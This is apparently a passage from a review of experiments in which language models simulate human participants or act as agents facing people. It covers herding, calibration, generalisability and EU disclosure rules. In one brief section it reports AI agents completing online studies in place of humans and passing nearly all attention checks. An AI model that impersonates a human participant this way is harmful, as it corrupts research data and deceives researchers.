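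Several other differences could matter. Ouyang and Sui's markets were shorter, and their prompt showed prices from only the last three periods, while Henning and colleagues supplied a file of market history. Neither team varied these features one at a time. Chance could also explain some of the difference, because Henning and colleagues ran only three markets for each model. When they mixed all six models in one market, prices stayed near 14 in two runs and formed a bubble in the third.

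Whether language models create bubbles also depends on the model version and the prompt. In Ouyang and Sui's markets, Llama 3.1 70B produced the largest gap between price and fundamental value, while prices with the newer Llama 3.3 70B stayed within about 0.2 units of the fundamental value of 14. Bubbles grew when prompts encouraged traders to follow trends and shrank when prompts directed them to the fundamental value.

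*Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?* (del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes, 2025) studied a simpler market, in which traders only forecast the price. It used language models to repeat an experiment in which six people forecast a price for 50 rounds and their average forecast largely determined it. The experiment had two versions, both with a stable price of 60. In one, an average forecast of 70 led to a price of about 69.5, so a mistaken forecast seemed nearly correct. In the other, the same forecast led to a price of about 50.5, so traders could quickly see the mistake.

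In del Rio-Chanona and colleagues' experiments, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 reproduced the main human result. Prices reached 60 quickly when forecasts were self-correcting and slowly when they were self-confirming. This happened only when the models could see their reasoning from at least three earlier rounds and ran at a setting that made their answers more random. Even then, their strategies varied less than people's. Henning and colleagues also found less variety in the models' trading strategies. Both studies give reason to doubt that many copies of one model can represent a varied group of people.

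### Why the models herded less

Hansen and Lee, two Federal Reserve economists, studied herding in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025). Herding means ignoring one's own information to follow other traders. They used four language models to repeat a 2009 experiment that Cipriani and Guarino ran with 32 finance professionals. An asset was worth either 0 or 100. Traders acted one at a time, and each saw the earlier trades and a private signal that was right 70% of the time.

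When the price responded fully to each trade, the models planned to follow their signal, whichever one they received, in 61% of decisions, compared with 46% for the professionals. In a version where the price barely moved, the figures were 97% and 51%. Hansen and Lee call such decisions rational and suggest that AI advice might lead to fewer bubbles.

The models' written reasoning shows a less flattering cause. They often calculated the asset's value from their signal alone, which gives 70 after a good signal and 30 after a bad one. In one session, four sales in a row had pushed the price down to 15.52. A model decided it would buy even if its signal was bad, because 30 was more than 15.52. It ignored the four sales, which suggested that other traders had received bad signals.

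Following the crowd, or herding, can be sensible. When the price barely moved, it would have been the best choice in more than a third of decisions, but the models never did it. After Hansen and Lee told them when herding was profitable, they herded in 47% of decisions, and their average expected earnings rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the game's currency. So the original result doesn't show that models judge markets better than professionals. It is also weak evidence of how investors would respond to advice from a model, because no investor took part.

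Small changes to the wording had large effects on some models. When Hansen and Lee changed the good signal from white to red and the bad signal from blue to green, Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the wrong choice in every decision, even though the instructions explained the colours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was hardly affected.

By contrast, telling the models to act like a typical human driven partly by greed and fear changed almost nothing. Horton and colleagues' personas probably worked better because they included a goal, such as maximising the total payoff, that directly implied a choice.

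### Right on average, wrong about the effect

Researchers often justify simulated participants by showing that a model reproduces some known human results, and then trust it on new questions. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, argue that this cannot establish a result about people, because the model's errors on the new question may differ between the groups being compared.

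Suppose that people in a dictator game give $30 to a person and $20 to a program, and that a model predicts these amounts:

| | To a person | To a program | Average | Effect of the program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | $30 | $20 | $25 | −$10 |
| Simulated people | $27 | $23 | $25 | −$4 |

The simulation predicts the overall average exactly, and each prediction is off by only $3. But it underestimates the effect by 60%, because it predicts too little giving to people and too much to programs. Adding more simulated participants would narrow the confidence interval without correcting this error.

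Large comparisons have found the opposite error, with simulations exaggerating effects. Hullman and colleagues cite a study by Cui and colleagues that used language models to repeat 156 experiments in psychology and management. The models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced statistically significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people. A model that produces significant effects almost everywhere will reproduce most true effects, but it won't help researchers tell which effects are true.

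This also limits the use of simulations as pilots. Most ideas researchers try have small effects or none, so a slightly biased model could produce many false leads. Hullman and colleagues still consider simulated pilots less risky than replacing participants, as long as researchers then test the promising designs on people.

A safer method, which they call statistical calibration, uses human data to correct the simulation:

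corrected average = simulated average + (human average − simulated average for the same people)

Suppose the researcher in the example also recruits 200 people and randomly assigns half to each version. On average, they give $31 to a person and $19 to a program. The model predicts $27.50 and $22.50 for these people, so the corrections are +$3.50 and −$3.50. Adding them to the simulated averages of $27 and $23 gives $30.50 and $19.50, an effect of −$11. The estimate would have been −$12 from the human data alone and −$4 from the simulation alone.

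The corrected estimate is closer to the true −$10 because the 200 people happened to be slightly unusual, and the model had predicted part of how they differed. The gain in precision depends on how well the model predicts differences between individuals. So far the gains have been modest. In one study of moral dilemmas, adding 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones was worth at most 1,275 extra human decisions. Researchers who recruit enough people to measure the model's errors may already have enough to answer the question without the model.

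### Predicting reactions to newer AI

A model's training text may include the experiment it is simulating, so a good match with human results could come from memorization. Most commercial developers publish only the cutoff date of their training text, so Hullman and colleagues recommend testing such models on situations from after that date. They cite a 2025 review in which only one of 53 studies had compared a model with people on new scenarios.

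This requirement is especially awkward for reactions to AI, because people's experience of AI has changed most in the situations after the cut-off. Experience seems to matter, since people who had used AI more reacted less harshly to it in both the Chinese sales calls and the emoji-counting experiment. If a researcher asks a model whose training text ends in 2024 how someone would bargain with a 2026 agent, the model has to extrapolate from reactions to much weaker systems.

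Horton and colleagues argue that language models can handle new conditions better than older simulations because they reason about a described situation instead of following a fixed rule. That may help when the change is a new price or tax, whose consequences a model can work out, but it helps less when people have changed their minds about AI through using it. Horton and colleagues suggest trusting simulations most where the training text covers the subject well. By that rule, simulated reactions to the newest AI systems deserve the least trust.

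Some reactions may be easier to predict than others, because people's concern for whoever receives a program's earnings probably changes slowly, while their beliefs about how well a program plays can change with each new release. Researchers could test this by recording a language model's predictions before a new system comes out and running the experiment with people afterwards. Calibrating the model to human data can correct outdated predictions, but only if the data are recent.

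### Participants who use AI, or are AI

Participants in online experiments can paste the instructions into a chatbot or send an AI agent in their place. In 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that between 33% and 46% of workers on a crowdsourcing site had used a language model when paid to summarise research abstracts. Chatbots are particularly good at summaries, so the rate in a bargaining game could be much lower. However, the estimate predates the agents that can now complete a whole online study by themselves.

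This can distort an experiment even if AI use is equally common in every group. Suppose again that people give $30 to a person and $20 to a program, but that a fifth of the participants are AI agents that always give $50. The averages become $34 and $26, so the measured effect shrinks from $10 to $8. If the agents gave more to programs than to people, the effect would shrink further, and if they gave less to programs, it could grow. Random assignment doesn't prevent this, because it spreads the agents across the groups without removing them.

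Researchers have long used attention checks, such as an instruction to pick a particular answer, to detect careless participants, but these checks no longer identify humans. In 2025, the political scientist Sean Westwood built a survey-answering AI agent that passed 99.8% of standard attention checks. Other measures make AI use less convenient. In a second study, Veselovsky and colleagues found that asking workers not to use language models and disabling copy and paste cut estimated use from about 30% to roughly half that. Researchers can also record keystrokes, since a long answer that appears all at once was probably pasted, but an agent can imitate typing.

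Tasks with live interaction leave participants less time to consult a chatbot. The ten-second limit in Ferraz and Houf's auction would hinder a person who copies text between windows, though not necessarily a program that plays on its own. Supervised laboratory sessions are the most reliable protection, but they usually involve far fewer people.

Researchers who expect some AI use can instead provide a model and record when participants consult it, as Niszczota and Grützner did with their emoji counters. The record is complete only if participants have no reason to prefer their own chatbot, which is more likely when the supplied model is good and they aren't penalised for using it.

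## Predicting real effects from experimental results

Even an experiment with attentive human participants measures an effect only for those people, in that setting, at that time. Managers and regulators usually want to know what will happen somewhere else, and predicting that requires a calculation based on an assumption the experiment cannot test.

### From an average to a prediction

To predict an average effect in a new place, a researcher needs the effect for each kind of person and setting, and the share of each kind in the new place:

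predicted effect = sum of (share of each group in the new place × effect for that group)

Suppose 400 paid participants decide insurance claims in a laboratory, and a random half of each group gets advice from a program. The second column of this invented table shows how many more correct decisions people make per 100 claims when they have the advice.

| Person and type of claim | Effect of advice | Share in the laboratory | Share at an insurer |
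|---|---|---|---|
| New to the job, simple claim | +12 | 60% | 10% |
| New to the job, complex claim | +2 | 20% | 10% |
| Experienced, simple claim | 0 | 15% | 30% |
| Experienced, complex claim | −8 | 5% | 50% |

The laboratory average is 0.6 × 12 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.15 × 0 + 0.05 × (−8) = +7.2. Weighting the same four effects by the insurer's shares gives 0.1 × 12 + 0.1 × 2 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.5 × (−8) = −2.6. A tool that helped in the laboratory would do harm at the insurer, because it misleads experienced people on complex claims, and complex claims handled by experienced people make up half of the insurer's work.

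The second figure is also much less certain. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the 95% interval for the laboratory average is about 5 to 9. The interval for the insurer is wider, from −7.3 to +2.1, because half of that prediction depends on 20 participants. Recruiting 100 people of each kind, still 400 in total, would narrow it to between −5.0 and −0.2.

No calculation can make up for a group that is missing from the experiment altogether. Medicine has a serious version of this problem. *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability* (2021) notes that cancer trials include few African Americans, even though this group has a higher risk of many cancers.

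The calculation also assumes that the two places don't differ in any other way that matters. If the insurer fines its staff for mistakes, experienced people may check the advice more carefully than they did in the laboratory, and the −8 would no longer apply. *Non est Disputandum de Generalizability?* (List, 2020) describes a 2005 test of such adjustments, in which Hotz and colleagues used a training programme's results in four places to predict its effect in a fifth. List takes their findings as grounds for some optimism.

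Since no two places are identical, a critic can always find a difference. List writes his paper as a mock trial, in which a prosecutor dismisses Louis Pasteur's anthrax vaccine because all 50 sheep in the test were white. List argues that authors should describe how their setting differs from the one they want to predict, and critics should then explain why a difference would change people's preferences, beliefs or constraints. By this standard, a fine for mistakes is a relevant difference, unlike the colour of a sheep.

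### Why people may behave differently in a laboratory

Levitt and List (2007), in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal About the Real World?*, doubted that people are as generous in daily life as they are in economic games. In their model, a person's satisfaction with an action has two parts:

U(a, v, n, s) = M(a, v, n, s) + W(a, v)

W is the value of the money the person earns from action a when the stakes are v. M is the moral satisfaction or discomfort from the action, which also depends on social norms (n) and on how closely others are watching (s). Someone who keeps all the money in a dictator game raises W but lowers M. Closer scrutiny lowers M further, so the person gives more.

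Laboratory participants know that a researcher is recording their choices. In a 1994 dictator game by Hoffman and colleagues, 46% of participants gave away at least $3 of $10 under ordinary conditions, but only 16% did so when the researchers could not tell who had made which choice. Levitt and List acknowledge that two other studies cast doubt on this result. In a later experiment, showing a pair of eyes on the computer screen raised the share of people who gave anything from 55% to 88%.

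Stakes and wording also affect results. When Carpenter and colleagues raised the sum people could share from $10 to $100, the median gift fell from 40% of the total to 20%. Cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma differed widely depending on whether researchers called it the "Community" game or the "Wall Street" game.

Participants may also differ from the people whose behaviour a researcher wants to predict. Most are student volunteers, while people who are good at making money in a market tend to stay in it. The resulting bias can go in either direction. In trust games in Costa Rica, chief executives were considerably more trusting and more trustworthy than students.

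### Testing a cause instead of a level

Researchers usually defend laboratory experiments by saying that they test how something works and that nobody should read their averages as forecasts. List makes this defence more precise by separating claims about levels, such as "people give $25 of $100 to a stranger", from claims about differences, such as "people give $10 less to a program than to a person". Every feature of the laboratory affects the level. But if being watched adds the same amount to both gifts, it doesn't change the difference between them.

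Suppose people in a laboratory give $30 to a person and $20 to a program. If scrutiny added $5 to each gift, they would give $25 and $15 in private, and the gap would still be $10. But people may feel that keeping money from a person looks worse than keeping it from a program. If scrutiny therefore added $12 to the person's gift and $3 to the program's, the private gifts would be $18 and $17, and the gap would shrink to $1.

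List accepts this limit, which economists call an interaction between the treatment and the setting. It is serious for AI experiments because the two sides of the comparison differ in whether another person is affected, which is what moral feelings depend on. Predicting the direction of a difference is therefore safer than predicting its size. Even a correct size can mislead, since a 5-point effect is much larger relative to a starting level of 3 than to one of 300.

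Levitt and List think laboratory experiments can reveal mechanisms. They are as cautious about generalizing from field data as from laboratory results, because findings from one market don't necessarily apply to another.

### Cooperation with AI in the United States and Japan

Most experiments sample people from only one country. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) compared 600 people in Japan with 604 people in the United States from an earlier study. Each person played one game once, with either a human or an AI agent. The researchers set the agent to cooperate as often as people in the same role had cooperated with each other.

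In the trust game, the first player could end the game with 30 points each or let the second player decide. The second player then chose between 70 points each, and 100 points for themselves and none for the first player. Other participants played a prisoner's dilemma. The table shows the share of people who cooperated.

| Role | US, human partner | US, AI partner | Japan, human partner | Japan, AI partner |
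|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game, first player | 74% | 78% | 68% | 79% |
| Trust game, second player | 75% | 34% | 66% | 56% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% | 41% | 42% |

The clearest result is that more than half of the Americans took the 100 points when they played second. Mistrust can't explain this, because they already knew that the agent had cooperated.

Karpus and colleagues conclude that this exploitation is absent in Japan, but their data don't support so strong a conclusion. Japanese second players also cooperated less with the agent than with humans, by 10 percentage points, though the difference was not significant. If 66% is the true rate with humans, their interval for the odds ratio is consistent with a rate with the agent between about 39% and 71%. They calculate that the study had only a 23% chance of detecting a gap of the size they observed in Japan. Their data better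 support the finding that the gap in the trust game was smaller in Japan than in the United States. In the prisoner's dilemma, they found no significant difference between the countries in their regression.

Guilt may be one reason. On a scale from 0 to 6, Japanese participants who had exploited the agent rated their guilt at 2.5 on average, compared with 0.7 among Americans. But the researchers asked only after the game, so they can't tell whether expected guilt prevented exploitation. They suggest that Japanese participants may have been more likely to think of a human who stood to lose, or may have cared more about their reputation.

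The American data show that people like these participants exploit a cooperative agent in such a game, but not that people in general do. The Japanese data make the general claim doubtful, but with only two countries, any difference between them could explain why the results differ. Language, economic conditions and the websites used for recruitment all differed, and the team collected the Japanese data after the American data.

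This was hard to predict from experiments between people. Karpus and colleagues cite a survey of 1,506 studies that found little variation in human cooperation across 70 societies. A firm relying on those studies might have concluded that testing its AI in one country was enough.

Running an experiment in many places lets researchers look for the causes of differences in behaviour. Henrich and colleagues, whose research Levitt and List describe, ran nearly identical games in 15 small-scale communities and connected the differences in play to daily life. The Orma, who already collected household contributions for schools and roads, recognised the public goods game as similar and gave generously. If reactions to AI also varied with some measurable feature, such as the belief that machines have feelings, researchers could use that feature to predict behaviour in countries where no experiment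 has been run.

With the two samples available, we can apply the formula above only to a mix of American and Japanese users, not to users in Brazil, for example. If 60% of a service's users are American and 40% Japanese, second players should cooperate with its agent about 0.6 × 41 + 0.4 × 10 = 29 points less than with a person.

### List's four conditions

List proposes that every study should report four things, so that readers can judge where its results apply:

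- **Selection:** how participants came to take part, and how they compare with the people in the target setting.
- **Attrition:** who dropped out or did not comply, and why.
- **Naturalness:** how closely the task, the setting and the time available resemble the target.
- **Scaling:** which features of a programme must stay the same if it grows. A preschool that succeeded with a city's 20 best teachers may not succeed when it needs 2,000.

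Karpus and colleagues suggest that driverless taxis, whose progress depends on whether other road users give way, may catch on in Tokyo before New York if people behave in traffic as they did in the games. Given the four conditions, that is a large step from the experimental results.

*Selection.* The Japanese participants came from an online job site. About 69% were men, and the average age was 45. Cyclists and pedestrians in Tokyo are a more varied group.

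Of the 1,163 people who logged in, 600 finished. About 19% failed a comprehension test about the game, and another 30% left early or found no partner. Only people waiting for a human could be left without a partner, so the human and AI groups may have differed in patience. The researchers reduced this problem by making some participants wait for the AI as well.

*Naturalness.* This is the weakest point. Players made one anonymous decision for a bonus of at most ¥200, or about $2. The agent's points went to nobody, whereas a taxi carries passengers and earns money for its owner. Judging by the experiments of von Schenk and colleagues, people would tend to exploit a taxi less because others benefit from it. The risk of injury to a cyclist who misjudges a taxi would also tend to reduce exploitation.

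A single game can't show what happens once thousands of self-driving taxis are on the road. If people learn that the cars always brake, they may cut in front of them more often, and the operator may then reprogram the cars.

The Chinese debt-collection trial by Choi and colleagues, in which AI callers recovered less money than people did, does better on the same conditions. The lender chose borrowers at random from its own overdue debts, so volunteering could not bias the sample. Borrowers who ignored every call stayed in the results because the lender still had their repayment records. The debts and calls were real. The trial is therefore about as good a guide as an experiment can be to the effect of AI callers for that lender at that time.

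Every borrower in the study was a customer of one online lender and owed more than 300 yuan, so the result is weak evidence about bank customers elsewhere. Human callers also closed most of the gap, so a lender that dismissed them because the final gap was so small would end up with a larger one.

### Why results about AI go out of date

Participants in AI experiments react to something that keeps changing, whereas a medical trial of a drug still describes the same drug ten years later. Karpus and colleagues collected their Japanese data between June and August 2021 and published the study in March 2025. ChatGPT appeared in between, so the participants formed their idea of an AI agent when few people had ever had a conversation with one.

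One remedy is to study a property of a system instead of a product. An experiment on "GPT-4 as an adviser" tests a model that firms have since replaced. An experiment that compares advisers with error rates of 5%, 15% and 25% gives results that a researcher can apply to a later model by measuring its error rate. This works only if people respond to the property alone, and not to the model's reputation or fluency. Studying properties is a reason to use stylised programs, which Alekseev and Strobel rate high for control but low for naturalness.

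People learn from experience, which can remove an effect that looks like a fixed human trait. Kahneman and colleagues found that people were reluctant to trade away something they had just received, but List later found this reluctance only in inexperienced traders. Participants in experiments have little time to learn, since they typically use an algorithm for an hour, whereas an employee may use it for years. Levitt and List point out that people in a laboratory also can't ask friends or experts what to do.

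Learning could reverse the result of an AI experiment. Suppose a new tool lowers output by 8% in the first month, while people get used to it, and raises it by 4% in every later month. A one-month trial would find a loss of 8%, but the average over the first year is a gain of (−8 + 11 × 4) / 12 = 3%. The comparison group can learn too. In Werner's pricing experiments, people in three-firm markets had largely caught up with the programs by the third match.

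**Firms redesign jobs.** Most experiments give people a tool and leave the rest of their work unchanged. In the insurance example, a company might respond to the results by letting software decide all simple claims alone, leaving only complex ones to its staff. If 20% of those staff are new and 80% experienced, and the effects in the table still hold, the advice changes their accuracy by 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × (−8) = −6.0 instead of −2.6. The tool has changed the shares the prediction depended on. A firm that foresaw this might give the advice only to new staff, which would turn the loss into a gain.

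The average effect of chatbot messages in laboratory experiments could also be smaller than the effect of the messages that customers see. A researcher may test one neutral message, while a company can test hundreds and keep the one that sells most. Levitt and List cite the economist Edward Glaeser's observation that, outside the laboratory, sophisticated organisations look for ways to exploit other people's mistakes.

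**Rivals adopt too.** Suppose two shops each have 100 customers, and one installs an AI assistant that attracts 10 customers from the other. It now has 110 customers to its rival's 90, an apparent gain of 22%. If both shops install the assistant and total demand stays the same, each has 100 customers again and both pay for the software. The comparison correctly measured the advantage of being the only adopter, but a government that applied the 22% to every shop would predict growth that never happens.

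This is an equilibrium effect, and it can also go the other way. At the German petrol stations, margins rose only when every local rival seemed to have adopted pricing software. Tsvetkova and colleagues explain more generally that people and machines influence each other, so nobody can work out a group's behaviour by adding up individual responses. Researchers have to randomise whole markets or model how firms respond to each other.

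### The same question in the laboratory and the field

The best way to check a laboratory result is to test the same question in a real market. List did this with dealers in sports cards. In the laboratory, dealers who received higher offers supplied better cards, although nothing forced them to. He then sent buyers to the same kind of dealers at a card show, where the dealers didn't know they were being studied. Paying more had little effect on quality unless the buyer could have the card graded and might come back. Dealers who had refused to join the laboratory experiment also seemed less generous at the show, but there were too few of them to be sure.

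Benz and Meier compared how the same people gave to two charities in a laboratory experiment and outside it. People who had never given to the charities before gave them 60% of their money in the experiment. People who gave nothing in the two years afterwards had given more than half. Giving in the laboratory was related to giving outside it, but predictions of these people's later donations based on their laboratory gifts would have been badly wrong.

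None of these tests involves AI. The nearest comparison for AI is between Werner's laboratory markets and the German petrol stations, which showed the same pattern in pairs of firms. Werner's firms had no production costs, so their price was also their margin. It rose by 60% when programs replaced the people setting prices at both firms, compared with an estimated 38% rise in margins at the petrol stations. The similar size of these figures is partly luck, because the laboratory allowed only six prices and nobody knows exactly what software the stations used. The agreement in direction is more impressive because so much else differed.

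Comparing what people say with what they do with real money is also informative. The attitude surveys that Karpus and colleagues reviewed gave mixed results for Japan. A review of 50 studies reported that people in Japan and Korea viewed robots less positively than people in Western countries did, while other research found that Japanese people were more likely to believe that robots have emotions. The team therefore predicted that Japanese participants would exploit AI agents, perhaps less than Americans would. The attitudes alone could not settle which behaviour to expect, but one of the paid games showed a large difference between the two countries.

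In the two AI trials where researchers collected expert forecasts, the forecasts were wrong in opposite directions. Experts were too optimistic about the tools that developers used in METR's trial and too pessimistic about AI job interviews. Two cases are too few to estimate how accurate experts usually are, but they are a reason to run a trial even when experts agree.

A large-scale check of this kind would require many matched pairs of experiments. Collins says in *Generalisability* that systematic evaluations of how well applied behavioural trials carry over are limited, even without the complication of changing AI systems.

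### The EU's duty to tell people they face an AI

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that this duty falls on the provider, the organisation that develops the system or sells it under its own name. The provider must design the system so that people get a clear notice from the start of their first interaction. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, and national authorities do most of the enforcement.

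The duty to give notice does not apply when a reasonably well-informed and observant person would find it obvious that they are dealing with an AI. *Article 50* also exempts some systems that the law authorises for detecting or investigating crime.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give more detailed guidance, but only their content had been approved in July 2026. The Commission planned to adopt them formally once translations into all EU languages were ready. They apply only from formal adoption, but the duty itself does not depend on them.

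The guidelines limit the duty to systems built for a genuine two-way exchange, in which the AI communicates directly with a person. A sales chatbot or an AI debt collector would therefore need a notice, but software that sets petrol prices in the background would not. An assistant that suggests replies to a human support agent seems not to need one either, because the agent stands between the AI and the customer. Some of the largest effects of AI on people in the earlier experiments came from systems that this duty doesn't cover.

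For the systems the law covers, the experiments imply that some people will buy, promise or share less after a notice, but how much less is hard to predict. Disclosure cut purchases by about 80% in the Chinese sales calls, whereas a label made almost no difference in Mutzner and colleagues' public goods game. The law also requires notice at the start, which is when disclosure reduced sales most in the Chinese calls.

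The effect of a notice should depend on how many customers would otherwise mistake the AI for a person. Suppose a chatbot sells to 20 of every 100 customers who think it is a person and to 4 of every 100 who know it is a chatbot. If nobody would recognise it without a notice, the notice reduces sales from 20 to 4 per 100 customers. If 70% would recognise it anyway, the notice reduces sales from 8.8 (0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 4) to 4. More customers probably recognise an AI now than at the time of the Chinese trial, which would reduce the effect, but better voices could make an AI harder to recognise.

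The wording of disclosures also makes their real effects harder to predict. In Ferraz and Houf's auctions, prices depended on how they described the AI, and they point out that the Act does not specify what people should be told about it. A company could comply with a bare notice or with one that praises its system, and the two might change behaviour differently.

Experiments that randomise notices within a single firm cannot measure how people and companies would react once everyone expects a notice. People may start to treat a caller who gives no notice as human and trust it more. That would help honest firms with human staff, but also fraudsters who use AI and ignore the law. Companies may move sales back to people or give customers a reason to stay on the line.

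Lower sales also don't show whether the policy works, because the Commission aims to let people make informed decisions and decide how far to trust what they hear. If a notice makes customers hang up on a chatbot, it helps those who were being offered a bad loan but may cost money to those who were being offered a good one. A test would need to offer customers loans of known quality and check whether those who get a notice choose better.

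A company that uses the same chatbot inside and outside the EU could estimate the law's real effect by comparing the change in sales among its EU customers after the law takes effect in August 2026 with the change among its other customers. This difference-in-differences estimate would be too small if the company added notices everywhere at once, or if many EU customers were already getting them before the law required it.
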